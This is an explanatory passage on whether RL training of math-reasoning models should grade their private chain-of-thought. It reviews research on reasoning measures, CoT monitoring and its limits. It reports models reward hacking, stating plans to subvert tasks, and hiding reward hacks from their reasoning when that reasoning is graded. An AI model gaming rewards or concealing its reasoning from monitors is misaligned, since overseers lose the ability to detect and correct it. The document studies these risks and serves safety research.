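Many of the experiments described so far did not require a choice between grading private reasoning and grading the written solution. Policies such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base write one continuous text, and the grader reads all of it. Systems that train policies to write proofs grade the finished proof. DeepSeekMath-V2's grader receives only the problem and the proof, and the self-assessment that earns part of the reward is also in the written response. The reward for DeepSeek's R1-Zero covers only the answer and the format, so it doesn't grade the private reasoning directly.

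OpenAI says it does not punish a model for what it writes in its private reasoning, which *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes as the model's "private space where it can think whatever it wants". The company has a practical reason for this because, according to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), it already reads its models' reasoning to detect reward hacking and treats this monitoring as an important part of its safety strategy.

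Training changes both the private reasoning and the written proof, whichever one developers grade. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so rewarding a good proof also makes the reasoning before it more likely.

### Two measures of working notes

If a reward depends only on the answer, the private reasoning may end up neither helping the policy nor informing a reader. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used two measures to test for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

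Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the policy's answer depends on its notes. The team cuts the notes off after k tokens, makes the policy answer at once, and records the probability pₖ that it gives its original answer. With the full notes of T tokens, the probability is p_T. The score is

CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability of the answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at some point in the notes. Measured in bits, the score depends on where the jump comes:

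| When the answer becomes likely | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before the notes begin | 0 |
| Halfway through | 0.27 |
| At the very end | 0.53 |

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the notes alone. The team deletes the answer wherever it appears in the notes, then asks another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the notes to an answer, once with the original question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o-mini can also reply that it found no answer. The published formula would count two such replies as a match, so anyone who reuses the measure should decide how to treat them.

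Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. The notes "the problem contains a 2 and a 7, and multiplying them gives 14" could score well on both, because the policy may have needed the multiplication to reach its answer, and a reader can repeat it without seeing the question. Conversely, a complete derivation gets a CIR near 0 if the policy could have answered without it.

### What an outcome reward does to the notes

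Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can check. The tasks included small sudokus, matrix manipulation, counting letters and some geometry. With an outcome reward, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means cutting the notes short made almost no difference to the answer.

In one case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, stopped writing notes and in their place wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

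One explanation is that the policies did not need notes for these tasks. To test this, the team trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the policy without notes did about as well as the one with notes, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, notes raised accuracy by 18 points.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Tasks with informative notes before training also tended to have them afterwards (the rank correlation was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

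On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The declines on the puzzles are therefore weak evidence that the same would happen in competition mathematics, where a small model can rarely reach an answer without working through the problem.

### Teaching better notes

For eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero, Yu and colleagues tried a short stage of supervised training before ordinary training with an outcome reward. The stronger model o3-mini wrote example notes as if teaching a student, leaving out the final answers, and the policy learned to imitate them.

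| Example notes per task | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Even two examples helped, and the benefit lasted through training that never graded the notes. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Some of that gain may come from the methods in o3-mini's notes rather than their clarity, because the examples taught the policy how to solve the puzzles.

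The team also rewarded the measures directly, without any examples:

reward = outcome reward + SR

In other runs, the team rewarded CIR instead of SR. To save computation, they estimated it from ten cuts rather than a cut at every token. Rewarding either measure generally also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. On tasks where the policy almost never succeeded, the extra reward did not reliably help it find correct answers.

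With equal weights, a wrong answer with clear notes scores 1, the same as a right answer with unclear notes. A smaller weight on SR would keep right answers ahead. A policy can also exploit SR by copying the question into its notes to make them self-contained. A stricter version of the measure removes any restatement of the question before scoring, and the notes' scores still improved under it. The notes' vocabulary became narrower than after supervised training, but this is a minor drawback if the steps are clearer.

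### The case for grading the notes

Errors begin in the private reasoning, which a grader that sees only the written solution cannot check. Such a grader can reject a bad argument, but it cannot tell whether the policy derived its answer or guessed it and then built an argument to fit. This makes no difference for a single proof, because a valid proof is valid regardless of how it was found. It matters more for the policy's next problem, where the guess may be wrong and the argument for it persuasive but invalid.

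Readable notes also help people check a model's behavior. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a frontier model often stated explicitly in its notes that it planned to subvert its task. GPT-4o, given simple instructions, detected reward hacking very effectively by reading those notes. In OpenAI's later tests, a monitor that read the notes did much better in almost every setting than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

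Earlier work suggests that training can make reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues found that training on right answers alone could make solutions to grade-school problems harder to follow. They then trained a small model to judge solutions and rewarded a larger one for correct solutions that the small model accepted. People working under a time limit became better at checking the larger model's solutions. Because the larger model wrote a single text for each problem, the experiment supports grading a solution for readability but provides less evidence about notes that a model writes before its solution.

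The monitoring results show that notes are useful to read, which doesn't mean that developers should grade them. OpenAI concludes that developers should not, and keeps the notes out of the reward so that they stay useful.

### The case against

Private notes have to contain mistakes. In the problem about primes for which p² + 2 is also prime, a sensible way to begin is to try 5, 7 and 11, notice that the results are all multiples of 3, and guess that this always happens. That pattern would deserve almost no credit as a written proof, but noting it is how the policy finds the proof. A grader that penalizes every invalid or unjustified step would discourage the search along with the errors. Ding and colleagues saw something similar. When they penalized flawed solutions, their policy corrected itself less often.

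Most of the dispute concerns honesty. A policy can satisfy a grader of its private reasoning by reasoning better or by writing reasoning that only looks better, and the grader can't tell which from the text. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi takes the strictest position and argues that developers should train only on final outputs. On this view, developers discover misbehavior by reading the private reasoning, so if they also train on it, the model learns to keep its misbehavior out of it, and they lose this method where they most need it.

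Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which the reward put direct pressure on the model's private reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before.

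The comparison run makes it more likely that grading the notes caused the decline. But Google's run was small and not part of any production model, and the figures concern reward hacking, not mathematical errors. Rewarding valid algebra gives a policy less incentive to conceal anything than penalizing certain plans does, but no experiment here measures how much that difference reduces concealment in the notes.

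A model's private reasoning may become less informative even if nobody grades it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some weakened faster than the institute expected. In one of the institute's tests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, and that reinforcement learning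 can increase its control over what it writes in its private reasoning.

OpenAI's view changed within a year. In December 2025, it found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did little harm to the notes, though it had examined only two training runs. In March 2026, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, it expected models to become harder to monitor through their notes as they scale.

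If a model's private reasoning is becoming less useful anyway, developers give up less by grading it. But a model with more control over its private reasoning can also adapt it to a grader more easily. This second consideration seems stronger while people still rely on the reasoning to catch misconduct.

### Reasoning that no longer does anything

Both sides tend to assume that the policy uses its private reasoning to reach its answer. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of what a trained model writes is left over from earlier in training and no longer serves a function. Reinforcement learning makes text more likely if it appeared alongside high rewards, whether or not the text caused them. Once the policy can produce the answer without its private reasoning, the useful and useless parts of that reasoning earn the same reward, and nothing removes either.

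The essay's main example is a model that decides on loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model learned to follow the rule while writing notes about other things, such as income. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote these notes. When Andy Arditi made it answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that did not ask for analysis.

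The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the model mostly does not need its notes. That is plausible, but the notes may have helped somewhat. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about 48% and 63% of its above-chance accuracy when it answered immediately.

Further loan experiments fit the general mechanism better. After training, the model tended to mention a relevant fact more often if mentioning it had been associated with right decisions before training, and less often if it had been associated with wrong ones. A rule that approves applicants with *negative* net income leads the model to mention income less, because a model that discusses income usually favors applicants with higher income.

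A hard proof takes many steps, unlike a loan rule, which takes one step to apply, so private reasoning in mathematics is less likely to consist entirely of leftover habits. It can still contain some habits that were once associated with success, such as rechecking a result that the policy no longer gets wrong. A grader that rewards these passages reinforces text that has no effect on the answer. Cutting the reasoning short, as in CIR, is one way to find such passages.

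A penalty for length would remove some of this text, as a commenter on the essay suggests. The essay's author agrees but advises against the penalty because it could lead the model to compress its reasoning into a form that people cannot read. In the loan task, the penalty would probably eliminate the notes, along with any evidence they still contain of how the model learned to decide.

### Compromises

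For most training in mathematics, grading only the written solution is the best default. It trains the model to write what a reader needs, leaves the policy free to explore, and puts no direct pressure on the notes. The written solution has to be a full derivation, because a grader can't judge the reasoning from a bare statement like "the numerator is 14". Developers should remove the notes before the solution reaches the grader, and verify that none remain. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leaks of notes into grading among the ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model. It also mentions the harder problem that habits the model learns for the graded solution can spread to the notes, because the same model writes both.

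Developers who want better private reasoning can briefly train the model on supervised examples of clear reasoning early on. Yu and colleagues did this in their experiment, and 64 examples were enough for most of the benefit. The model's reasoning is never scored during this training, so it has no score to learn to exploit. Later training may undo the improvement, although it did not in that experiment.

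*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a separate stage after the main training that rewards notes for being informative about the model's own output, without using human labels or a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose notes had become less useful for monitoring, and all three improved. Because this reward does not favor or penalize particular content, the model has less to gain by leaving something out. Like CIR and SR, the reward does not test validity, since "2 × 7 = 14" is highly informative about the answer 14 whether or not the step is valid.

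Giving the notes a small weight in the reward throughout training keeps their effect small only in groups with both right and wrong answers. With a weight of 0.05, a full score for the notes adds only about 0.1 to a solution's advantage in the earlier group of three right and five wrong answers. If all eight answers are right, only the notes can make the rewards differ, and GRPO magnifies that small difference, while Dr. GRPO does not. As the policy improves and more groups get every answer right, the notes supply more of the training signal under GRPO.

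Another compromise is to grade the private reasoning on some problems and leave it ungraded on others, so developers can check it there. Exempting a random fifth of the problems would not achieve much, because the same policy handles them all and what it learns from the graded problems carries over to the rest. A small separate run with no grading of private reasoning, as in Google's test, is more informative. Developers can then compare how often the two policies mention a guess, a shortcut or a reward hack that other evidence confirms.

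It also helps to separate grading from monitoring for misconduct. One model could score only the mathematics in the notes, while a different model looks for misconduct and never affects the reward. A policy that learns to write tidy mathematics may still stop recording its guesses. Developers can watch for that by measuring CIR and SR at intervals without rewarding them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends a similar approach for monitoring in general, with one indicator for each of five conditions that useful notes must meet. Each condition depends on the one before it, so when several indicators worsen together, the earliest in the sequence shows where the monitoring first failed.
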